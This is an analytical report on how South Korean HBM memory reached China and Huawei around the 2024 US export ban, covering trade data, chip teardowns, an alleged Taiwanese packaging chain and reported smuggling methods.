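South Korea's trade statistics show a peak in December 2024 and a sharp fall afterwards. Chip exports reached a monthly record of $14.5 billion in December, helped by HBM and ordinary DDR5 memory, according to KED Global's *Korea's 2024 exports hit all-time high, driven by chips, shipments to China*.

Data from individual factories are more useful. KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) reports that exports of "multi-chip packages", a category that includes both HBM and phone memory, fell 62.3% from Samsung's plants and 29.8% from SK Hynix's between December and January. SK Hynix sold little HBM to China, so a rush by Chinese customers to buy before the deadline would explain the larger fall at Samsung. But Korean exports of the same products to Taiwan also fell by half, and Samsung was waiting to launch an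 improved version of its HBM3E, so the ban was probably only one of several causes.

Broader chip export figures are much weaker evidence, although the press has often linked them to HBM. Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* (2025) reports that South Korea's chip exports to China were 22.5% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier and 31.8% lower in February. The two declines total about $3.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide HBM sales were only $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024, so lost HBM sales can't explain most of the drop.

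The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reports that Samsung's sales in China rose 53.8% in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won ($45.8 billion), and that analysts widely attributed the increase to HBM stockpiling. But the increase was worth about $16 billion, and even if Samsung sold all 11.4 million stacks that year, they would account for only 10% to 17% of it. The average price of Samsung's memory chips rose about 63% over the same period, which probably contributed far more.

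When the US announced the ban, South Korea's trade ministry said that Samsung exported some lower-grade HBM to China but that the amount was small relative to sales, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. At the prices above, 11.4 million stacks would be worth only 1% to 2% of Samsung's 2024 sales, so the ministry could have been right even if the stockpile was very large by Huawei's standards.

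The closest thing to a second estimate comes from CSIS, whose industry sources said Huawei had enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of planned production. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, the 805,000 chips would contain about 5.8 million stacks, and Huawei would need about 7.8 million if a quarter of packages failed. CSIS's account supports a stockpile of several million stacks, but it doesn't show that Huawei had 13 million.

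### How the memory could reach Huawei

Despite the licence requirement for sales to Huawei, one of Reuters' sources said that the company was using Samsung HBM2E in its Ascend chips.

SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold the memory stacks to other Chinese customers, who "funneled" them to Huawei. Such a customer could design its own chips and order more memory than it needed, or buy memory just to resell it.

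CSIS writes that Huawei bought the memory "potentially via shell companies", which have little or no business of their own and exist to hide the real buyer. CSIS names no such company, but Huawei has obtained other restricted goods through third parties. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend logic dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, and SemiAnalysis says that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo.

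The suppliers' replies do not rule out either route. Samsung declined to comment to Reuters in August 2024 and would not discuss its customers with The Korea Times in April 2025. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei*, a 2023 report about memory found in Huawei's phones, Samsung said it had not traded with Huawei since the 2020 sanctions. Investing.com's *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025) reported the companies' responses after investigators found Samsung and SK Hynix stacks in separate samples of the 910C. Samsung said it strictly followed US export rules, and SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after 2020. Both companies could be telling the truth about their direct customers even if those customers supplied Huawei.

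It is harder to tell whether Samsung had reason to suspect that the memory was being diverted. Seven million stacks would fill 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, shipped only 507,000 Ascends in all of 2024, most of them 910Bs with four stacks each. Samsung should have questioned orders on that scale from smaller firms. But any company that expected to lose its supply within weeks had good reason to buy several years' worth, so a large order alone did not prove diversion.

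### Which sales were legal?

The table applies the US rules of 2024, before the HBM ban took effect, to each kind of sale.

| Transaction | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Samsung sells to an unlisted Chinese company for that company's own chips | Generally legal |
| Samsung sells to Huawei, or to another buyer it knows is acting for Huawei | Illegal without a licence |
| Samsung sells to a disguised buyer for Huawei, with no reason to suspect it | Probably no violation by Samsung, but one by those who arranged the purchase |
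| An unlisted Chinese company resells its stacks to Huawei | Illegal without a licence |

Samsung's rushed shipments before 31 December were therefore legal if they went to ordinary Chinese customers for their own use. Those customers could still use the memory in their own chips after the ban. But a legal first sale did not entitle them to pass the stacks on to Huawei, before or after the deadline.

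CSIS blurs this distinction when it writes that the delay gave Huawei "ample time to legally acquire HBM chips". The delay gave that time to other Chinese companies, not Huawei. If Huawei had been free to buy the memory in its own name, it would have had little reason to use shell companies.

### From 13 million stacks to 1.6 million chips

SemiAnalysis converts the stockpile into Ascend 910Cs by dividing by the eight stacks in each package:

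*13,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,625,000 packages*

Huawei could assemble at most this many chips, and fewer would work because some packages fail. CSIS's industry sources say about 75% survive, midway between the rates assumed by Epoch AI and by Grunewald and Akula.

The calculation also assumes that every stack went to Huawei. Baidu, Tencent and others were buying HBM as well, and there is no published figure for how much they kept. The second row of the table shows the result if they kept a fifth, a share chosen only for illustration.

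| Stacks reaching Huawei | Packages assembled | Working at 80% | Working at 75% | Working at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.30 million | 1.22 million | 1.14 million |
| 10.4 million | 1.30 million | 1.04 million | 0.98 million | 0.91 million |

Huawei also used HBM in the chips it made before the ban. Its 507,000 Ascend chips from 2024 would have contained at least 2 million stacks, at four per 910B. If those stacks are part of the 13 million, Huawei had enough left at the end of the year for at most 1.4 million 910C packages, before any losses. It has drawn on that supply since, and Epoch AI expects it to use the last of the stacks in chips made in 2026.

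## What do teardowns show about the memory inside Huawei's Ascend chips?

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart and sells reports on them, has found Samsung HBM2E in one Ascend 910C and SK Hynix HBM2E in another. These teardowns confirm that Huawei has used foreign HBM, but they don't show when Huawei got the memory or who supplied it. It could have come from the stockpile or from shipments after the ban.

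### How analysts identify a stack

A teardown usually starts with the methods that do the least damage. Markings on the outside of a package identify the finished product and may include a date code, but that code gives the package's assembly date, not the date the memory stacks were made. An X-ray shows how many dies and stacks are inside and where they sit. The analyst can then remove the lid and measure the stacks from above.

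Counting a chip's memory stacks from above can give too high a number if the package contains dummy dies, which are blank pieces of silicon that help keep it flat. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes the original Ascend 910 as holding four HBM2E stacks and two dummy dies, so mistaking the dummies for memory would give a count of six.

Analysts examine a memory stack by cutting through it, polishing the cut surface and viewing it under an electron microscope. The cross-section shows the number of layers, their thickness and the spacing of the copper wires that run through them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes such an examination of Micron HBM3E, which had twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die. TechInsights also studied the bonding materials between the layers and how Micron had cut the dies from the wafer. These details vary between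 makers and generations. For example, Samsung fitted twelve DRAM dies into its HBM3E by making each one thinner than in its HBM3, according to TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*.

The best evidence of who made a stack comes from delayering, in which the analyst strips away a die's wiring one layer at a time and photographs each layer. Chipmakers often put their name or initials, a design code and a year into the metal. The year normally refers to the design, which may stay in production for years, so it doesn't show when the chip was made. If the marks are missing, the analyst can still compare the layout with dies from known products.

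Simple arithmetic provides a further check. In a press release carried by Semiconductor Digest, TechInsights divided the 192 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia processor by its 64 DRAM dies and got 3 gigabytes per die. If the 910C uses eight-high stacks, it also has 64 DRAM dies:

*128 GB ÷ (8 stacks × 8 dies) = 2 GB per die*

That is right for a 16-gigabyte HBM2E stack. But Nvidia's H800 has 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM3, so capacity alone can't separate the two generations.

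None of these steps shows when a particular stack was made, but an electrical test might. The published HBM standard provides a register for the stack's maker, serial number, and year and week of manufacture. To read it, an analyst needs a stack that still works and access to its test connections, so this test has to come before any cutting.

### The Ascend 910B in 2024

TechInsights' earlier *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* found that TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 and that the chip's logic die had interfaces for HBM2, the memory family that includes HBM2E. TSMC could legally make chips for Huawei until September 2020.

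Most observers thought the later 910B was made in China. When an independent chip photographer published images of the 910 and 910B logic dies, Tom's Hardware attributed the 910B die to SMIC. The images showed how the two designs differed, but the designer creates the layout, so the layout alone doesn't show which factory made the die.

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (October 2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC. The article relied on unnamed people who knew of an unpublished report. Bicheno's *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (2024) confirms that the findings leaked before TechInsights published them.

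heise online's *Surprise* set out three possible explanations. Huawei might have been using dies it had stored since 2020, TSMC might still have been making them, directly or through another company, or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. The last was the least likely, because TechInsights had been able to identify Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor as SMIC's work. Microscopy could do less to decide between the other two, since a stored die and a recent one from the same production process look much alike.

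The evidence for the second explanation came from TSMC, which alerted the US Commerce Department after it received a suspicious order for something resembling Huawei's processor, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. Investigators later traced the dies to Sophgo, the Chinese designer that had bought them from TSMC. The link was uncertain at first, and The Korea Times (2024) cautioned that the dies TechInsights found might not have come through the customer TSMC had reported.

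TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US rules changed that year. Both statements could be literally true if Sophgo placed the orders. Huawei also denied ever launching the 910B, heise online reports.

Public discussion of the 910B teardown was mostly about the logic die. TechInsights finished analyzing the whole package in 2024, so it may have identified the memory for its clients then.

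### The Ascend 910C in 2025

Sources also disagreed about the origin of the 910C before anyone published a teardown. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* said that the chip had only one logic die and "has nothing to do with TSMC". Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies.

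On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had released its first analyses of the 910C to subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public on 3 October, drawing on a statement from TechInsights. The company had found foreign components in "multiple samples" and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. It found Samsung memory in one sample and SK Hynix memory in another.

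The 910C's published specifications imply a speed per wire that matches HBM2E, the generation identified by teardown. The two methods are independent, so the generation is fairly certain, at least for the chips that TechInsights opened.

Bloomberg doesn't report the total number of samples, their origin, any date codes or serial numbers, or how many stacks TechInsights examined in each package. The number of stacks examined could matter because a single package could in principle contain memory from two makers. TrendForce reports that the 910C has two silicon interposers joined through the substrate beneath them. Each presumably carries one logic die and four stacks, so Huawei could use a different maker's memory on each.

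Huawei did not reply to Bloomberg, which had asked for comment during a week-long Chinese holiday. The other companies did.

| Company | Response to the 910C findings |
|---|---|
| TSMC | The die appears to be the one analysed in October 2024, and TSMC has since stopped making and shipping it. TSMC has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. |
| Samsung | It complies with US export rules and has no business relationships with the entities they name. |
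| SK Hynix | It ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions and complies with the law. |

Neither memory maker disputed making the stacks, but neither said when it made them or to whom it sold them.

TSMC's answer was more informative because a logic die is made to one customer's design, so TSMC could match the die to a particular product and say that production had stopped. If TSMC is right, the logic dies in these 910Cs date from 2024 or earlier. The memory could still be newer, since Huawei had a large store of TSMC dies and could have attached newly bought memory stacks to them.

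Two samples are also too few to estimate how much of Huawei's memory came from each maker. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the stockpile, at most 1.6 million of the 13 million stacks, or 12%, came from companies other than Samsung. If SK Hynix made all of those, Huawei never mixed makers within a package, and TechInsights picked its two chips at random, the chance of finding one chip with each maker's memory was about 22%. With an even split between the makers, it would have been 50%. The finding is therefore consistent with SemiAnalysis's figures, but also with almost any others. For a random sample of two with this result, the 95% confidence interval for SK Hynix's share runs from about 1% to 99%.

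### Newer Ascends and other Chinese accelerators

The evidence on the Ascend 950 series is weaker than the evidence on the 910C. For the 950PR, it consists of Huawei's specifications and the purported photograph from which Epoch AI inferred that the chip doesn't use HBM. Epoch AI describes two logic dies in the middle of the package, what look like input/output dies beside them, and large memory modules above and below. It also says that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, might have designed something for Huawei that follows no published standard.

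TrendForce, like Huawei, calls the same memory HBM. A cross-section could settle the disagreement by showing whether the modules contain stacked dies with copper wires running through them.

A teardown of Huawei's 950DT, scheduled for release in the last quarter of 2026, would reveal more about smuggling. TrendForce describes the chip's HiZQ 2.0 memory as a proprietary HBM technology, but the brand name doesn't show who made the DRAM dies. Epoch AI expects the 950DT to use a mixture of Chinese and smuggled memory. The two should be easy to tell apart, because a Korean maker's dies would match those in accelerators that TechInsights has already opened.

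Cambricon, Biren, MetaX and Baidu's Kunlun business also design Chinese accelerators, but no teardown of their 2026 products appears to be public. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* argues that Cambricon will need large amounts of HBM. This makes foreign memory in Cambricon's chips plausible, but the article's example of a Chinese accelerator with foreign memory is Huawei's 910C. Korean memory in another company's chip would also differ legally if that company wasn't on the Entity List and had bought the stacks before the ban.

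### Can the part reveal the route?

The 910C teardown doesn't show that the chip's memory was smuggled, though some coverage has treated it as proof. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, for example, describes the TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix components as smuggled. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory stacks, and Patel and colleagues believe that most of Huawei's foreign memory entered China before the ban, when other Chinese companies could still buy it legally.

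TechInsights had its 910C by 25 August 2025, almost eight months after exporters had to comply with the ban, so Huawei could have bought and packaged the memory in that time. A few stacks could also be much older, because Samsung and SK Hynix began mass production of HBM2E in 2020 and Huawei had a few months to buy it legally before the restrictions of that September.

What the memory's generation reveals about its source depends on which generations smugglers were carrying, and analysts disagree about that. Patel and colleagues alleged in April 2025 that intermediaries were still sending HBM2E to China. If so, HBM2E in a 910C could have come from either the stockpile or later smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that the memory smuggled in 2025 and 2026 was HBM3 or HBM3E, in which case HBM2E would point to the stockpile.

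Epoch AI's assumption is hard to reconcile with the design of the 910C, the chip in which it supposes Huawei used the memory smuggled in 2025. HBM3 divides its 1,024 data wires into sixteen channels, compared with eight in HBM2E, and uses different signal voltages. A logic die designed for HBM2E would probably need new interface circuits to work with HBM3. If the 910C accepts only HBM2E, analysts will find HBM2E in every 910C with foreign memory, regardless of how Huawei obtained the stacks.

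Even if the 910C could use both types of memory, two samples would be too few to test Epoch AI's scenario. Its figures imply that smuggled memory supplied about 150,000 of roughly 610,000 910Cs, or a quarter. If the rest contained HBM2E, two chips chosen at random would both contain it about 57% of the time. Analysts would need to sample eleven chips before the chance of finding only HBM2E fell below 5%. Real samples are also unlikely to be random. If Huawei used its oldest memory first, the earliest chips to reach a laboratory would mostly contain stacks from before the ban.

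Other findings would say more about the route.

| Finding in an Ascend chip | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Korean HBM2E, date unknown | Fits both the stockpile and later smuggling |
| Korean HBM2E made before the ban | Slightly favours the stockpile |
| Korean HBM of any generation made in 2025 or later | Rules out the stockpile |
| Korean HBM3E, date unknown | Favours a source other than the stockpile, which was largely HBM2E |
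| Traces of an earlier mounting on the stack | Someone removed the memory from another package |
| Serial number that matches the maker's sales records | Identifies the first buyer |

A stack's manufacturing date shows only the earliest it could have entered China. A stack made in March 2025 can't have entered in 2024, but one made in March 2024 could have spent a year with a distributor in Taiwan before someone smuggled it in. Such a delay is quite possible for an older product such as HBM2E. The date must come from the stack itself, since a 2025 date code on the package would show only that Huawei's suppliers assembled the package that year.

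Finding HBM3E in an Ascend chip would be strong evidence of a new source, but not necessarily of smuggled stacks. Someone in China could legally buy an Nvidia H200 under the January 2026 licensing policy and remove its HBM3E. Traces of old solder or resin could show that a stack had been removed from another product, and TechInsights already studies those materials when it examines a stack. A stack without such traces would be harder to interpret, because a careful workshop might leave few.

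Serial numbers could help investigators trace the memory further than other teardown evidence. Memory makers generally record which production lots they sell to which customers, so Samsung or SK Hynix could probably identify a stack's first buyer. Investigators would then need that buyer's records to find the next buyer, much as they needed TSMC's orders to trace the 910B to Sophgo.

They would also need chips from more than one source. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some clients to find their own memory. If those clients use different suppliers, two Ascends of the same model could contain memory stacks that reached China by different routes.

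## Did a Taiwanese distribution and packaging chain send Samsung memory to China in 2025?

The chain may have sent Samsung memory to China, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL were moving Samsung HBM2E into China by attaching it to cheap processors. Faraday's accounts show a sudden jump in sales of AI products just after the ban. The margin on those sales was so low that Faraday was probably reselling expensive parts. The allegation depends on the buyers wanting only the memory and not the processors, and the accounts don't show whether they did.

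### The allegation

According to Patel and colleagues, the memory passed through three companies. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor for Greater China, shipped HBM2E to the design service firm Faraday. Faraday had the packaging house SPIL attach the memory to a cheap logic die made on a roughly decade-old 16-nanometre process. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could detach the memory and use it in other chips. Patel and colleagues called the shipments "technically allowed", because the rules treat memory that shares a package with a weak processor as part of that processor.

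Until delivery, the same chain could have produced a lawful custom chip. The arrangement was a diversion scheme only if the buyers never wanted the processor.

Patel and colleagues give one reason to think they didn't. They believe the packages were made to come apart easily, which no buyer of a working server chip would want. But they present this as their opinion and cite no sample or document. The point matters most for SPIL, whose engineers must have noticed if they joined the parts with an unusually weak bond, but may have seen only a routine order from another Taiwanese company if they used their normal methods.

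In September 2025, Patel and colleagues described the same products as "non-functional chips with HBM", a more serious charge than using a cheap die. The exemption for combined packages requires processing to be the dominant function, which it can't be if the chip doesn't work. If the September description is right, the shipments probably needed a licence, and the April article was wrong to call them technically allowed.

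The September article adds that SemiAnalysis disclosed the scheme privately in late January 2025, less than a month after exporters had to comply with the ban. That is very little time to set one up from scratch. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, and a new logic die also takes months to make. Either the companies began work before Washington announced the ban on 2 December 2024, or Faraday used an existing die. Both are plausible, since companies had months of warning.

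The allegation has spread, but it still rests on one research firm. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, an interview with Patel and a colleague, Patel says that Huawei itself was receiving HBM through the "Faraday-CoAsia loophole". The April article made the allegation in a passage about Huawei's memory supply, but it identified the recipients only as "Chinese companies". The interview offers no new evidence for the link to Huawei.

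### What Faraday denied

On 17 April 2025, the day after the article appeared, Faraday denied removing memory from packages, shipping memory to Huawei, and having any direct or indirect dealings with Huawei.

Faraday could have said all of this truthfully and still have played the role SemiAnalysis described. SemiAnalysis alleged that Chinese buyers, not Faraday, removed the memory, and the April article didn't say that Faraday shipped anything to Huawei. The denial of indirect dealings is the broadest, because it would be false if one of Faraday's customers had been buying for Huawei, but Faraday could speak only about what it knew. TSMC made a similar denial, although its dies had reached Huawei through Sophgo.

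The denials don't address whether Faraday bought Samsung HBM from CoAsia after the ban, had SPIL attach it to a 16-nanometre die, and sold the packages to Chinese companies other than Huawei. Denying any of that would have directly contradicted SemiAnalysis. The omission doesn't show that Faraday was hiding something, because design service firms rarely discuss their clients' products, and Faraday had good reason to respond first to the accusation of supplying Huawei, which was the most likely to bring penalties.

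CoAsia and SPIL do not appear to have responded publicly, and no government appears to have announced a finding against any of the companies. Samsung's comment on the 910C teardown does little to show whether the chain existed, because Samsung could sell stacks to CoAsia for a Taiwanese customer and still say it follows US rules.

### The jump in Faraday's sales

SemiAnalysis's main evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which Patel and colleagues wrote had "exploded since 2025". They printed a chart, but their text gives no figures. Faraday's accounts are more detailed and also show a jump.

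Faraday earns money from design fees, licences for ready-made circuit designs, and "mass production", which means selling finished chips to the clients who ordered them. Packages with HBM would fall under mass production. The table gives revenue in billions of New Taiwan dollars (about NT$32 to US$1). Some figures are calculated from reported growth rates.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Mass production revenue | Gross margin |
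|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 2.58 | 1.62 | 46.5% |
| Q2 2024 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 47.1% |
| Q3 2024 | 2.88 | 1.79 | 46.4% |
| Q4 2024 | 2.95 | 2.18 | 42.8% |
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 | 6.58 | 20.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 4.51 | 3.81 | 24.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 3.24 | 2.33 | 33.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.81 | 1.46 | Below 47.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.59 | 1.64 | 47.3% |

Faraday's mass production revenue tripled in the first quarter after the ban. Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) attributes the growth to mass production and sales of advanced packaging. Products for AI and high-performance computing made up 78% of mass production revenue, or about NT$5.1 billion. They accounted for at least two-thirds of the increase, even assuming they had made up all of the previous quarter's mass production revenue. Most of the growth therefore came from the kind of chip that uses HBM.

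The amount of unusual revenue depends on the baseline. Mass-production revenue averaged NT$1.81 billion a quarter in 2024, and sales above that level in the first three quarters of 2025 total about NT$7.3 billion, or $230 million. But 2024 was a weak year because of inventory adjustments, according to Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. Measured against the stronger last quarter of 2024, the excess is NT$6.2 billion, or about $190 million.

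If all of that money had paid for Samsung memory, it would have bought the equivalent of 7% to 14% of the 11.4 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sold to China before the ban. The real share would be smaller because the revenue also had to cover logic dies, packaging and Faraday's profit. But if a client bought the stacks itself and hired Faraday only to arrange the packaging, Faraday's sales might not include the memory's value.

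### What the low margin suggests

The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, tells more than the revenue does. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, Faraday's revenue rose by NT$4.48 billion, but its gross profit rose by only about NT$0.24 billion:

*0.24 ÷ 4.48 ≈ 5%*

For every extra NT$100 of sales, Faraday spent about NT$95 on making or buying the goods. That left about NT$5, roughly what a company would earn by buying expensive parts and passing them on for a small fee. HBM is an obvious candidate for such a part, since it accounts for so much of an AI chip's cost.

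So Faraday was probably handling HBM, or something equally expensive, in early 2025. That supports part of SemiAnalysis's account, but Faraday would have had the same low margin if it had bought the memory for a lawful AI chip.

Faraday also earned very little from the extra business. Its net profit rose by only about NT$0.1 billion ($3 million) from one quarter to the next. Buyers who can't get a product openly usually pay more for it, but if Chinese companies paid a premium for this memory, someone else collected most of it. A few million dollars is a poor return for the risk of US penalties. This makes it somewhat less likely that Faraday knowingly took part in a smuggling scheme, although it might have thought the shipments were legal.

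Faraday Technology's *Consolidated Financial Statements with Report of Independent Auditors* (2026) shows that inventories rose by NT$1.45 billion in the first quarter of 2025, to NT$2.53 billion, more than double their level at the start of the year. Faraday was taking in goods even faster than it was selling them, during the quarter in which SemiAnalysis says it privately disclosed the scheme. By the end of 2025, inventories had fallen to NT$0.96 billion.

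### Could lawful business explain it?

Faraday was doing advanced packaging work before the ban. Faraday Technology's *Faraday and Kiwimoore Succeed in 2.5D Packaging Project for Mass Production* (October 2024) announced that a joint project with Kiwimoore, a Shanghai designer of networking chips for AI systems, had entered mass production. "2.5D" is the general term for CoWoS-class packaging. A project that reached mass production in October could easily bring in its first large payments early the next year.

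The rapid fall in sales does not fit this explanation well, because a successful chip normally sells for several years. Faraday's mass production revenue fell by 42% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025), and by another 39% in the third, according to Faraday Technology's *Faraday Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). One large order would fit this pattern better, whether it came from a client building up stock of a real product or from someone collecting memory. Faraday announced new packaging projects from North American customers in October 2025, too late for them to have caused the jump.

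Some companies were buying early for reasons unrelated to HBM. Fidelity's *SK Hynix says some customers brought forward orders ahead of US tariffs* reports that companies were moving inventory to the United States in early 2025 because they feared American tariffs on chips. This could have raised a distributor's sales of ordinary memory, but it's a weak explanation for Faraday's growth, most of which came from AI and high-performance computing products.

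CoAsia's revenue is harder to interpret because it covers everything the distributor sells. The timing of its growth is still suggestive, because the ban alone should have reduced CoAsia's HBM sales. Some other source of growth must have more than offset any loss, and sales to Faraday are one possibility.

### Did the trade stop?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed their own disclosures had stopped the trade, "with revenue numbers returning to normal". They added that HBM might still be reaching China from other sources.

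Faraday's results are broadly consistent with this. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only 12% higher than a year earlier, though the low gross margin suggests that some of the unusual business continued. Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that fourth-quarter revenue was 4.9% lower than a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, mass production revenue was 75% lower than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. The gross margin had recovered to 47.3%, which Chen's *Faraday Technology posts profit decline in the first quarter* describes as the highest in 13 quarters.

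It is less clear that the disclosures caused the decline. The buyers may have received all the memory they ordered. A lawful client whose order was filled by the summer would have left the same pattern in the accounts.

### Can revenue measure smuggling?

In 2026, Epoch AI used the two firms' revenue to estimate how much HBM reached China illegally in 2025 and 2026. It treated revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled memory and converted that excess into gigabytes. It calls the estimate "highly speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

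The method is easiest to defend for the first half of 2025, when Faraday's extra sales were large and its margin suggested that it was using expensive parts. Even then, adding the two firms' sales together could count the same memory twice. If CoAsia sold $100 million of memory stacks to Faraday and Faraday sold the finished packages to China, the memory would add $100 million to CoAsia's revenue and at least as much to Faraday's. Epoch AI's note on the method mentions no correction for this.

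For 2026, rising memory prices make the method much less reliable. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) reports that the value of world memory exports reached a record in April 2026, while the volume was about the same as a year earlier. Such price rises can greatly increase a company's revenue. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that the September revenue of ESMT, a Taiwanese memory company outside the alleged chain, was 470% higher than the year before. If prices tripled, a distributor that used to sell $100 million of memory a month would take in $300 million for the same number of chips, and the extra $200 million would look like smuggling when compared with the old baseline.

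Other growth creates the same problem on a smaller scale. TWSE's *Revenues of all listed companies* (2026), a notice from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, shows that combined revenue for nearly all listed companies outside finance was 26.6% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A 2024 baseline would therefore be too low even for many companies that sell no memory.

Faraday's accounts show no sign that the flow continued into 2026. Its mass production revenue in the first quarter of that year was about NT$1.64 billion, below the quarterly average for 2024. Any excess in that quarter must have come from CoAsia, whose revenue depends more directly on memory prices than Faraday's.

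### Which records would settle it?

Both firms publish monthly revenue, which allows one further test. If CoAsia was supplying Faraday, its sales should have risen slightly before Faraday's, by a similar amount, and fallen at about the same time. If CoAsia's sales kept rising after Faraday's began to fall, other customers or higher prices must have caused the increase. But even a perfect match would show only that CoAsia supplied Faraday, which is legal.

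Faraday's customer records would be more useful. International accounting rules require companies to break down revenue by country in their annual accounts and to report any customer that provides at least 10% of the total, though not by name. Those figures could show whether the extra sales went to China and whether a single buyer accounted for them. Investigators could then ask Faraday for the buyer's name and find out what the buyer did with the packages. A company that spent $200 million on processors it meant to use should have servers full of them and software written for the chip.

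SPIL's records could show whether the processors were meant to work. If SPIL skipped the usual final tests, or shipped packages whose processors had failed, the customer probably didn't care whether they worked. The records should also list the bonding materials, which would confirm or refute the suspicion that the packages were made to come apart. Examining an intact package from early 2025 would also settle this.

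If Faraday used the "authorised" designer route under the January 2025 foundry rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security should already have a record of how many dies it bought. Investigators could compare that number with the number of stacks on CoAsia's invoices to see how much memory went with each processor. Linking the chain to Huawei would also require a memory stack from an Ascend chip with a serial number that Samsung's records list as sold to CoAsia after the ban.

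## How does memory reach China attached to other processors?

Smugglers reportedly arrange for Samsung and SK Hynix memory to be attached to weak processors, ship the packages to Hong Kong, and carry them to workshops in mainland China that remove the memory for resale. The Information, an American technology news site, described this route in its November 2026 investigation *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. The investigation's sources are largely anonymous, and nobody has published a figure for how much memory travels this way. Separate reporting on prices makes it likely that Chinese chipmakers are buying HBM on the grey market, but it doesn't show which route the memory takes.

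### From a design firm to a Shenzhen workshop

One of The Information's sources is a smuggler who owns a chip design firm. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, which draws partly on the hardware site Wccftech, describes him as a man in his forties who speaks Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. His firm looks ordinary on paper, and its processors, which no data centre would buy, give it a reason to order the best HBM in volume.

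Packaging houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach the memory to the processors. Stan reports that the packages then go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and that couriers and daily commuters carry them over the border in luggage and car boots. On the mainland, workshops heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory stacks and throw the processors away.

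SemiAnalysis described much the same method in its 2025 allegation against the Taiwanese chain. The memory in the new account is more advanced, HBM3E instead of HBM2E, and this time a participant admits what the processors are for. TechRadar notes that as late as February 2026, Grunewald and Akula described this gap in the controls as apparently contained.

The smuggler complained that many competitors have started using the same route, which makes it easier for regulators to notice, according to a Korean account of the investigation, *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026). He expects South Korea and the United States to step up enforcement and plans to sell most of his stake in the company next year. A broker in his twenties who sells smuggled memory inside China was less worried. He said he was doing his country a service and didn't think of himself as a smuggler.

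### How much memory do the workshops lose?

Many stacks crack or warp, but none of the press accounts gives a failure rate. The heat that frees a stack from the package can also damage the stack, especially if technicians overheat it or heat it too quickly.

The Information's sources now describe workshops recovering HBM by desoldering it, which some people in the industry had doubted was possible. When SemiAnalysis made its allegation against Faraday in 2025, Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." Wang had an obvious interest in saying so, but his objection has some merit for ordinary packages, in which hardened resin fills the gaps under the memory. It may not apply to packages designed to be taken apart. Nobody has publicly explained how the workshops deal with the resin.

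A salvaged stack can also fail later. Suppose a workshop's tests miss some of the damage, and 95% of the stacks it sells actually work. The chance that all eight stacks in an accelerator work is then:

*0.95⁸ ≈ 66%*

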